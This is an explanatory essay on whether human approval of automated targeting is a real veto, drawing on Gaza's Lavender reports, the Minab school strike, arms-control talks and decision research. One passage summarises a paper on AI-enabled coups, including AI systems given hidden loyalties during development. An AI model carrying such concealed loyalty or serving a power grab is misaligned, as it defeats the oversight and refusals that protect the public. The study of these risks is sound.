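# Human approval of automated force: when a veto is real and when it is a rubber stamp

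## What human approval is supposed to do

Human approval of automated force means that a machine may find a target, or propose an arrest or a search, but a person has to consent before anyone acts. Armies and police forces rely on it because software now does much of the sorting that staff officers and detectives used to do, and because the public and most governments still want a human being to answer for the result. The approver is the person whose formal consent the rules require, and a veto is the approver's power to refuse. A veto is nominal if the approver may refuse on paper but lacks the time, evidence, attention or protection to do so. It is real if the approver can refuse, the refusal stops the action, and the approver does refuse when the recommendation is wrong or unlawful. Both kinds usually leave the same paperwork, which records a name, a time and a consent.

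### One strike, from data to approval

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, gives an invented example based on kinds of software that Airwars reports are in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. An army is watching a town across the border. Its programs scan satellite images for changes and in one month mark twelve sites as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, so the army draws an electronic boundary around it and tracks every phone that crosses. One of these phones sends a text, which software intercepts and translates. The words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Telephone records match the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo.

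Another program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and it classes anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo has a seven. The analyst must look at the evidence and confirm or reject the score within three minutes, because the threat counts as imminent. The file holds machine-translated posts, contacts with enemy soldiers on social media, six phone calls to them in two weeks and three camera sightings near a base. The analyst reads only some of it and confirms the score. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone. Its software labels the objects going onto three trucks as crates and the four people loading them as men of military age. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

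The approver is the person who receives that recommendation and can order or refuse the strike. To the approver, the case looks solid: a suspicious building, a confirmed enemy, and a message about a launch. The summary may not show that nobody checked the translation, or that Christo would have been classified as a civilian if his score had been one point lower. Airwars wrote the story to show how such a chain can fail, so it doesn't show how often real ones do.

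*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. These phases are a fair guide to where the human approver fits in the process. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun in either of the first two. An approver who is brought in just before the attack is therefore working from choices that people and programs have already made.

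### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much a system depends on a person. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can step in. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. A distracted supervisor therefore lets everything through. A distracted approver should hold everything up, but one who approves out of habit will not.

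The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun explain that a weapon with a supervisor on the loop still counts, because it does not need the supervisor's input to work. It does not need to contain AI either, since some classifications include landmines. It is less clear how common the newer kinds are. The ICRC describes them as already here and spreading fast, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported activists' accounts of drones striking independently in a few conflicts, but no widespread rollout.

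A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or an action but leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun say these systems describe (by flagging trucks, for example), forecast (where enemy troops will move next) and recommend. The difference from an autonomous weapon matters most when the machine is wrong, because the weapon's false identification can lead directly to a death, while the support system's does harm only if a person acts on it. The reason for having an approver is that a person can stop the error. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this safeguard can fail in practice, because people who rely too heavily on the software may end up passively approving whatever it proposes.

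A decision-support system by definition leaves the decision to a person, so every such system has a "human in the loop." The phrase describes how the system is designed, but not whether that person ever says no or is able to.

### Catching mistakes and refusing orders

People who defend human approval tend to have one of two quite different jobs in mind, and often run them together.

One job of human approval is to catch mistakes. The translation may be wrong, Christo may have lent his phone to a cousin, or the crates may hold medicine. The value of this check depends on how accurate the approver is compared with the machine and on whether the two make different errors. As machines improve, this argument for a veto gets weaker. An approver who overrules a good system on bad hunches can make things worse.

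The approver's other job is to refuse force that is accurate but unlawful or illegitimate. Suppose the software correctly identifies the protesters a government wants dispersed and the parliament building it wants stormed. There is no error for the approver to catch. Better software would make the operation easier to carry out without reducing the need for someone to refuse it.

In a well-known case from August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building in Moscow, surrounded by a crowd of many thousands. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, with Alpha Group, the KGB's counter-terrorism unit, in a leading role. After inspecting the area, Alpha's officers judged that they could take the building but that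 a great many civilians would die, and they refused to go in. Other units were also holding back. The assault never took place, and the coup collapsed the next day.

Participants later disagreed about who refused first and whether a final order to attack ever arrived, so no single officer's memoir is enough to establish what happened. In January of the same year, Alpha had taken part in storming the television tower in Vilnius, an operation in which Soviet forces killed 14 civilians. Its refusal in Moscow therefore suggests that circumstances mattered at least as much as character. The officers in Moscow knew who was in the building, and their objection was not about faulty intelligence.

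*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that automated forces would remove this check. A coup needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and any of them may refuse. Would-be plotters know this, so the prospect of refusal deters attempts that therefore never enter the record. If machines can do the work of those soldiers, police and officials, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper describes several routes to such a coup: systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, systems given a hidden loyalty during development, and a small group keeping the most capable systems for itself.

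One reasonable reply is that designers could build military systems to refuse unlawful orders, which is close to what the three authors recommend. Another is that human refusal is an unreliable protection, as Vilnius shows, and doesn't inherently favour justice, since soldiers can also refuse to defend an elected government. The basic point still seems sound. A force that replaces a thousand soldiers with drones and one approver may keep or even improve its check on errors, but it reduces a thousand possible refusals to one.

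### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive does not require a human to always be in the loop, though officials have promised this. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for a defined period may satisfy the directive without approving any individual target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the directive exempts some categories and allows a waiver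 for urgent military need. The department can rewrite this policy without a vote in Congress. The policy covers weapons, and software that only recommends targets falls largely under other rules.

The United States used similar language in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it opened to other governments in 2023 and which several dozen have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding. It says that people who use or approve the use of military AI should be trained to understand the systems well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. This acknowledges the approver's problem but gives the approver no right to time, evidence or protection. It is also doubtful how much weight the declaration now carries.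 *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to the training and assistance under the declaration as work "previously done" and suggests that another international forum might take over some of it.

European Union law is far more specific about what an overseer needs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems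 to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

These duties do not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so an officer deciding on a visa has a stronger written claim to a usable veto than an officer deciding on an air strike. The visa officer may still have to wait, because the EU has moved to postpone the duties from the Act's original date of August 2026 to December 2027 for the group of systems that includes most police and border tools.

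Governments have tried to write an international rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to formulate what a United Nations transcript calls "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" and the question of how to characterise the weapons received particular attention in 2025, according to SIPRI.

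In September 2025, Pakistan's delegation distinguished judgement from control, according to the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce that harm. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Someone who clicks through recommendations has control but exercises no judgement, while an analyst who sees that a strike is unlawful but cannot halt it lacks control.

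The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an article on the outcome, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the drafting history explains why. 한겨레21 compared the final text with the chair's June draft and found many safeguards missing. One would have required a person's approval before an operating weapon substantially changed its targets or mission limits. Another would have capped the number of attacks it could make by itself. The draft had also banned use where nobody could foresee and limit the effects as the law requires. Israel's delegation objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the available information, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The American delegation called the clause redundant.

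Delegates also disagreed over word order. Portugal and Pakistan, among others, wanted "human judgement and control" because "control and human judgement" could allow a machine to exercise the control. 한겨레21 attributes the loss of the phrase "human control" to the United States and others. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made during the talks but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

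Those negotiations did not follow. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed to start them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the standpoint of an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

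The resulting mandate, adopted on 21 November 2026, directs the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and defers the question of whether it will be binding until the drafting is done. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

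Even a treaty on the majority's terms might not have covered Christo, because the talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and in the Airwars story a person recommends the strike. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments addressing this gap: bring decision-support systems into the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or give them no special treatment, as is the case now. They think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three.

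### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the weak safeguard

In February 2026 the question of where to draw the line, which had been debated in Geneva, became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them to the US Department of Defense on terms that ruled out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day be important to national defence. Department officials answered that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate terms to the military.

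On 27 February the department rejected the company's limits. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a dispute that was partly about who gets to decide. But the department's assurance and its policy do not quite match. "Human involvement" can mean a commander's decision to launch. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each target, "any lawful purpose" allows weapons with no approver at all.

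Anthropic drew its line between systems that act without a person and systems that wait for one. Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, thinks that is the wrong place to look for safety. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* begins with humanitarian law, which requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to tell civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. These judgements depend on circumstances. A civilian who joins the fighting, for instance, loses protection only while he takes part, so the lawfulness of attacking him can change within the hour.

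A decision-support system that generates targets identifies correlated features and gives the operator a finished profile without the context needed to interpret the data. The operator's consent is then a "nominal input" to a decision that the system's output has largely settled. Villar concludes that the human in the loop makes such systems look more careful than autonomous weapons but does not make them more careful. She exempts software that only displays information and leaves the operator to work out who is a lawful target.

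The argument is conceptual, not based on observations of operators at work, and is probably too strong. Long before software compiled target files, commanders approved files compiled by other people, and nobody thinks a summary makes judgement impossible. Christo's analyst had some of the underlying evidence on the screen but ran out of time. With an hour and a translator, the analyst might have made a decent decision using the same system. Part of Villar's objection is still serious, because a rule that requires only a person's authorisation is satisfied whether or not that person could judge anything.

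### Four conditions for a working veto

The presence of an approver settles little, so it matters what an approver needs in order to refuse. The Alpha officers' situation suggests an answer. They had seen the crowd for themselves and had hours to think. The plan depended on them, and because the plotters' authority was crumbling, disobedience was a risk they could survive.

The approver must be able to *know* when a recommendation is wrong or unlawful, which requires seeing enough of the evidence from sources other than the machine's own summary. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised this issue sharply. The approver also needs *time to think* and enough attention to do so, which is the concern behind the disputed reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza. The approver needs the *power to stop the action*, so that a refusal holds and the request does not simply go to a more willing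 colleague. Finally, the approver must be able to *refuse without severe personal consequences*. The law may oblige a soldier to disobey a plainly criminal order, but that obligation does not prevent the soldier from losing a career or going to prison for refusing. A veto that lacks any one of these four conditions can fail even when the other three are met.

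## Time per decision and the reports from Gaza

The best-known figure for how long an approver spends on a target, 20 seconds, comes from one unnamed officer in Israel's war in Gaza. People have since quoted it as the normal length of a review there. It may well be accurate for that officer, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the army. Focusing on review time also distracts from the more serious problem, which was how little the army asked the reviewer to check.

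### What the officers described

Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, then reported on two Israeli targeting programs. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender proposes people to target.

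In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described Gospel, software that sifts more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could handle and recommends sites to attack, including the homes of suspected junior militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that analysts once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new machinery produced 100 in a day. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person checked each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

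The journalist Yuval Abraham's report *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with the targeting software of the same name. The software starts from surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it identifies people who resemble them, for instance in their patterns of communication. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a cut-off, and anyone above it becomes a potential target. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when a marked person enters his family home.

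According to these officers, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found it right about the person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For supposed junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was that the target was a man, because the two military wings have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", reviewed dozens a day, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

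### Which claims rest on one person

Abraham attributes the 20-second figure to a single source, B., but +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, credits it to "intelligence officers". Many readers will have seen it attributed to the officers.

Other claims come from several sources. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, though B. said this was the peak and the number changed with the cut-off. Abraham attributes both the male-only check and the 10 percent error rate to more than one source, but on the check he quotes only B. at length. Three officers said they had witnessed the bombing of a family home when the intended target was absent. Several sources are better than one, but colleagues can repeat what they heard from each other, and outsiders cannot tell how much each officer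 saw directly. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their account.

The 10 percent error rate came from a sample check of whether people had a link to Hamas, and such a link does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Applied to 37,000 people, that rate gives 3,700 errors, but this assumes the sample came from a list drawn up at the same cut-off. B. said that officers lowered the cut-off when they ran short of targets, and that under broader definitions the machine began to flag police and civil defence workers. The error rate on the longest list was therefore probably higher than 10 percent.

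The dates don't fit together well either. If the army adopted Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, the check that targets were male began then. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. On those two accounts, the practice ended at about the time the army authorised it. One source may have misremembered, or units may have differed, but it is unknown how many days or weeks the 20-second checks continued.

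The human role went beyond B.'s check. His permission was subject to an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill, a step the officers describe as hurried too. Software took the number of people registered in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have fled. Two officers said the army allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant, 15 by one account and 20 by the other.

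### The army's reply and an argument about targeting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Their statement describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF say army directives require analysts to verify each target independently and to assess the expected military gain and civilian harm case by case. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) also calls some of the newspaper's claims baseless.

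The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, who commanded the AI centre of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold that officers set. He also stressed that humans make the final decisions. A database can hold such scores, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

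The point about verification is stronger, but it describes what the directives require, and the officers complain that the army relaxed that requirement in practice. The statement gives no review times and, as Elliott notes in *Expedient or Reckless*, does not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, tried to reconcile the officers' account with that of two Israeli legal scholars, Mimran and Dahan. By his summary, their *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024) holds that tools such as Lavender contribute only at a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, says they sometimes reject a proposed target and send it back. If that review worked throughout, B.'s check was not the last chance to catch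 a mistake. But a lawyer who receives a file with the identity already confirmed has little reason to check it again, and may spend the time on proportionality instead.

Elliott concludes that both sides are largely right. The Israeli scholars describe what the tools were designed to do and how the process should run, while the officers describe what happened to it under the strain of October 2023. He is especially worried by Fire Factory, another of the army's AI tools, which Mimran and Dahan say combines developing a target with working out which weapons suit it. Elliott wants different people to do these jobs, so that those who carry out strikes do not also decide who should be struck.

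Brian Cox, a legal academic and former military lawyer, attacked this analysis in comments beneath the article. He said that intelligence and operations staff rightly work side by side, that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file, and that commanders learn to apply the rules themselves. He also objected that a grave accusation rested on unnamed people whose reliability readers cannot judge. He thought it just as reasonable to conclude that the army cared about the law and used technology to comply with it. Elliott replied that Israel itself cites legal review as proof of lawfulness, so it is fair to ask how much review took place. He added that because no Israeli troops were in Gaza on 8 October, few of the first week's targets can have been too urgent for a full assessment.

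Cox is right that the absence of a lawyer doesn't prove that no one exercised judgement, and that anonymous testimony could not support a criminal conviction. But his own career is good evidence for taking time. He reviewed thousands of target files, often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and several times prevented strikes that he is sure would have killed civilians.

### What later reporting changed

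The most useful account since then is a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. In the first weeks of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. Many had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, a task that took from three minutes to five hours.

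That range is evidence that 20 seconds was not the army's normal practice. But in the same investigation, two people said the army had cut the requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. B. had said the same, though outsiders cannot rule out that the two newsrooms spoke to the same man. One insider defended halving the corroboration "because it's war" and objected only that soldiers sometimes skipped it entirely.

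*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper on how West Point cadets respond to machine advice, says in a footnote that the first reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. The footnote cites the Washington Post investigation and adds no evidence of its own. The point about commanders is persuasive, but dismissing the reports of such short reviews goes further than the investigation supports, since the investigation includes attacks with no check at all. Short reviews are also consistent with the footnote's account of command choice. Once commanders have decided that a list with one wrong name in ten is good enough, reviewers have little left to do, so their reviews are short.

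In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Noah Sylvia notes that outsiders cannot establish the facts unless the army gives them access to its systems. He still thinks the number of strikes makes it unlikely that people thoroughly analysed each target or that a military lawyer rigorously examined each one. On the present evidence, reviews in Gaza took anything from no time to five hours, depending on the unit, the target and the week, but the share of reviews at each length is unknown.

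### Could the army have taken longer?

An officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that in war there is no time to investigate every target. A rough calculation can test this claim. The time available for each file is the number of reviewers on duty, multiplied by the hours they have, divided by the number of files. Suppose the 300 soldiers worked in three shifts, with 100 on duty at any moment, and half of those on duty did nothing but vet names.

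| Time per name | Total work for 37,000 names | With 50 reviewers on duty day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 4 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 37 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 154 days |

Reviewers could therefore have spent half an hour on every name on the longest list and finished in about two weeks, or in a month with half as many reviewers, but five hours per name was not feasible. The estimate is crude, since the same staff also had to handle the Gospel's buildings, and a man's location has to be checked again on the day of an attack. Still, it suggests that reviewers could have spent well over 20 seconds on each name without bringing operations to a halt.

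B.'s own day also supports this. His checks were short because the task was to listen to a voice, not because he had too many to fit into his shift. At 20 seconds each, 90 targets take half an hour.

Elliott instead estimates the time per decision from the number of strikes. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that there were at most 50 lawyers on a rotating watch, and Elliott guesses from this that perhaps ten were available for targeting at any one time. Each lawyer would have had to clear 3.6 targets an hour, which leaves about 17 minutes per target.

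The 17-minute figure depends heavily on the number of lawyers and the rate of targets. With twenty lawyers, it is 33 minutes. +972 Magazine quotes another army count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 22 an hour, which would give ten lawyers 27 minutes per target. The Israeli historian Adam Raz, who spoke to The Washington Post, calculated a rate of roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, which would leave ten lawyers five minutes per target.

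A bigger difficulty is that strikes per hour don't measure reviews per hour, because armies keep target banks, which are lists of sites that analysts have investigated and officers have approved in advance. An air force can hit in one night targets that its analysts took a year to prepare, and the pace of those strikes doesn't show how carefully each target was reviewed. If 3,000 of the 3,600 targets had come from such a bank, the ten lawyers would have had only 600 new ones to examine in those 100 hours, at 100 minutes each. The opening days are therefore the weakest period from which to infer that reviews were rushed. They also came before the army adopted Lavender's lists, so they can't confirm or refute what B. said.

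Old approvals do become outdated, however. A lawyer who approved a building as a target in June could not have known about the families sheltering there in October, so somebody has to review the target again.

Target banks also run out. Officers who had served in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that 100 to 200 attacks a day had used up all the worthwhile targets in ten days in 2021 and in three weeks in 2014, which implies a stock of between one and four thousand. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of this war, and by mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). A pre-war stock of the old size would cover only a fraction of those targets, so staff must have approved most of them during the bombing. The average over the 35 days is about 18 targets an hour, or 34 minutes per target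 for each of Elliott's ten lawyers. This estimate is better than 17 minutes and less alarming, but it still assumes that the lawyers did nothing else and that every target reached them.

### Demand sets the time

How long a reviewer gets depends on how many approvals the commander wants. In the reports from Gaza, B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." One member of the army's targeting division told +972 Magazine that staff felt they were judged by how many targets they generated, and that there was no time to look deeply into any of them. Another officer told Abraham that on a day when attacks had slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

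When officers lower the cut-off to meet a quota, reviewers have more errors to find and less time to check each name. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90 percent right, so 100 people are on it by mistake. Commanders want more names, and a lower cut-off adds another 1,000 people, of whom only 70 percent are correctly listed because the evidence against them is weaker. The list now holds 400 mistakes, four times as many as before, and the same reviewers have half as long for each name.

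The large supply of targets could have allowed reviewers to be stricter. An officer called C. told Abraham that nobody minded when an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. If so, rejecting a doubtful name would have done the campaign almost no harm. But analysts who are judged by the number of files they complete have no reason to be strict.

The officer who said there was no time also argued that a junior militant is not worth an analyst's hours, so one must accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that come with it. If one name in ten on a list is wrong and a half-hour review catches half of the wrong names, an analyst finds one in every twenty files, which takes ten hours. Those ten hours spare a wrongly marked person and anyone at home with him. Armies devote far more effort than that to protecting one of their own soldiers. If reviewers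 caught fewer errors, it would take more hours to spare each person, but the number would have to rise a long way before the officer's argument looked sound.

Other armies are shortening the process too. Kahn and colleagues report that during the 2026 war, the American military's Maven system brought information on Iranian targets to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. Faster collection could give the approver more time to think, provided that commanders do not use all the time saved on extra targets.

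### What haste does to judgement

Psychologists have studied the tradeoff between speed and accuracy for more than a century, mostly with simple tasks that take a second or two. Wayne Wickelgren's review *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff and Information Processing Dynamics* (1977) describes the usual curve. People who must answer almost at once do no better than chance. With more time, their accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off. A target file is much more complicated than a laboratory stimulus, so the curve is only an analogy, though a helpful one. Cutting a review from five hours to four probably reduces accuracy very little, while cutting it from three minutes to 20 seconds could reduce it a great deal. The highest accuracy a reviewer can reach also depends on the evidence available. Someone who listens to a voice for an hour will be very sure that the speaker is a man but no better able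 to tell whether he belongs to Hamas.

Haste also changes what people look at. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson hid the odds and payoffs of gambles behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes volunteers opened while choosing between them. Under moderate time pressure, people mainly worked faster. Under severe pressure, they also ignored some of the information and switched to simpler ways of choosing, which was often a sensible response to the deadline. An approver under severe pressure will likewise skip some questions entirely instead of spending a little less time on each, and may never notice which ones were skipped.

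A machine's advice does not necessarily make up for having less time to decide. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022) with volunteers who searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some alone and others with an automated aid. Time pressure hurt performance with or without the aid when the advice came before the volunteers inspected the bag. When the advice came after they had formed their own view, the shorter time no longer hurt the performance of those with an aid. In most conditions, the person and the aid together still did worse than the aid alone.

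The subjects were laboratory volunteers looking at suitcases, and an intelligence analyst has knowledge that they lacked. But the order of events in the harmful condition resembles that in Gaza, where reviewers received the name with the machine's verdict already attached. Automation bias makes that worse, though it also occurs without a deadline. If the result carries over, a hurried reviewer who sees the verdict first may add nothing to a good system's accuracy, or may even reduce it. To catch errors, an army could ask the analyst for a judgement before revealing the verdict, though this takes longer because the analyst has to read the file.

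### When a short review is enough

Some quick judgements are very good. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs Without Visual Search* (1975), showed ten radiologists 20 chest films, half of them abnormal, for a fifth of a second each, which left no time to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists picked out 70 percent of the abnormal films. An expert can evidently see a lot at a glance when all the evidence is in one picture and she has years of practice at recognising disease. With unlimited time, however, the radiologists found 97 percent.

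A target file seldom offers such a picture. According to B., the most common error arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Reviewers who checked only that the target was male would catch the mistake if the phone had gone to his wife, but would miss it if the phone had gone to another man, however long they listened. To identify who had the phone, an analyst would need a recording of the right man's voice, a recent photograph or a second source, any of which can take minutes to hours to get. Extra time helps only if the reviewer is allowed to use it to get such evidence and the evidence is reliable. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which a reviewer could not correct by reading the same screen more slowly.

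Refusing can be much quicker than approving. To approve a strike responsibly, a reviewer must be satisfied about the person's identity, role and location, the people around him and the law, but one missing item is enough to refuse. The pre-war rule required two independent sources for a target, so a reviewer could see in 20 seconds that a file contained only one and send it back. A reviewer with a strict checklist and little time can therefore hold a real veto, as long as an incomplete file means no strike. When the army dropped the requirement for corroboration, the 20-second check became much less useful, because a file with no evidence besides the score now counted as complete.

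Long reviews also carry a risk, because people move while analysts deliberate. One officer told Abraham that the army had located a target at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Checking the house just before the strike might have prevented this, but studying his file more carefully that evening could not have. The source said officers sometimes made that last check and sometimes considered it enough that the target had been there a few hours earlier.

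## Whether the approver can see the evidence

An approver with plenty of time can still miss an error if nothing in the file reveals it. When the Israeli air force bombed that building in Gaza at 3 a.m., its information about who was inside was seven hours old. The American military's information about a building in Minab, a city in southern Iran, was about ten years out of date when cruise missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The building had become a primary school, and more than 150 people died. American analysts had had years to notice the change.

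### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* dates the conversion to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence and a separate entrance, according to CNN reporting described in Reed's (2026) *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's (2026) newsletter piece *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

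In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the note went no further because the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops its targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

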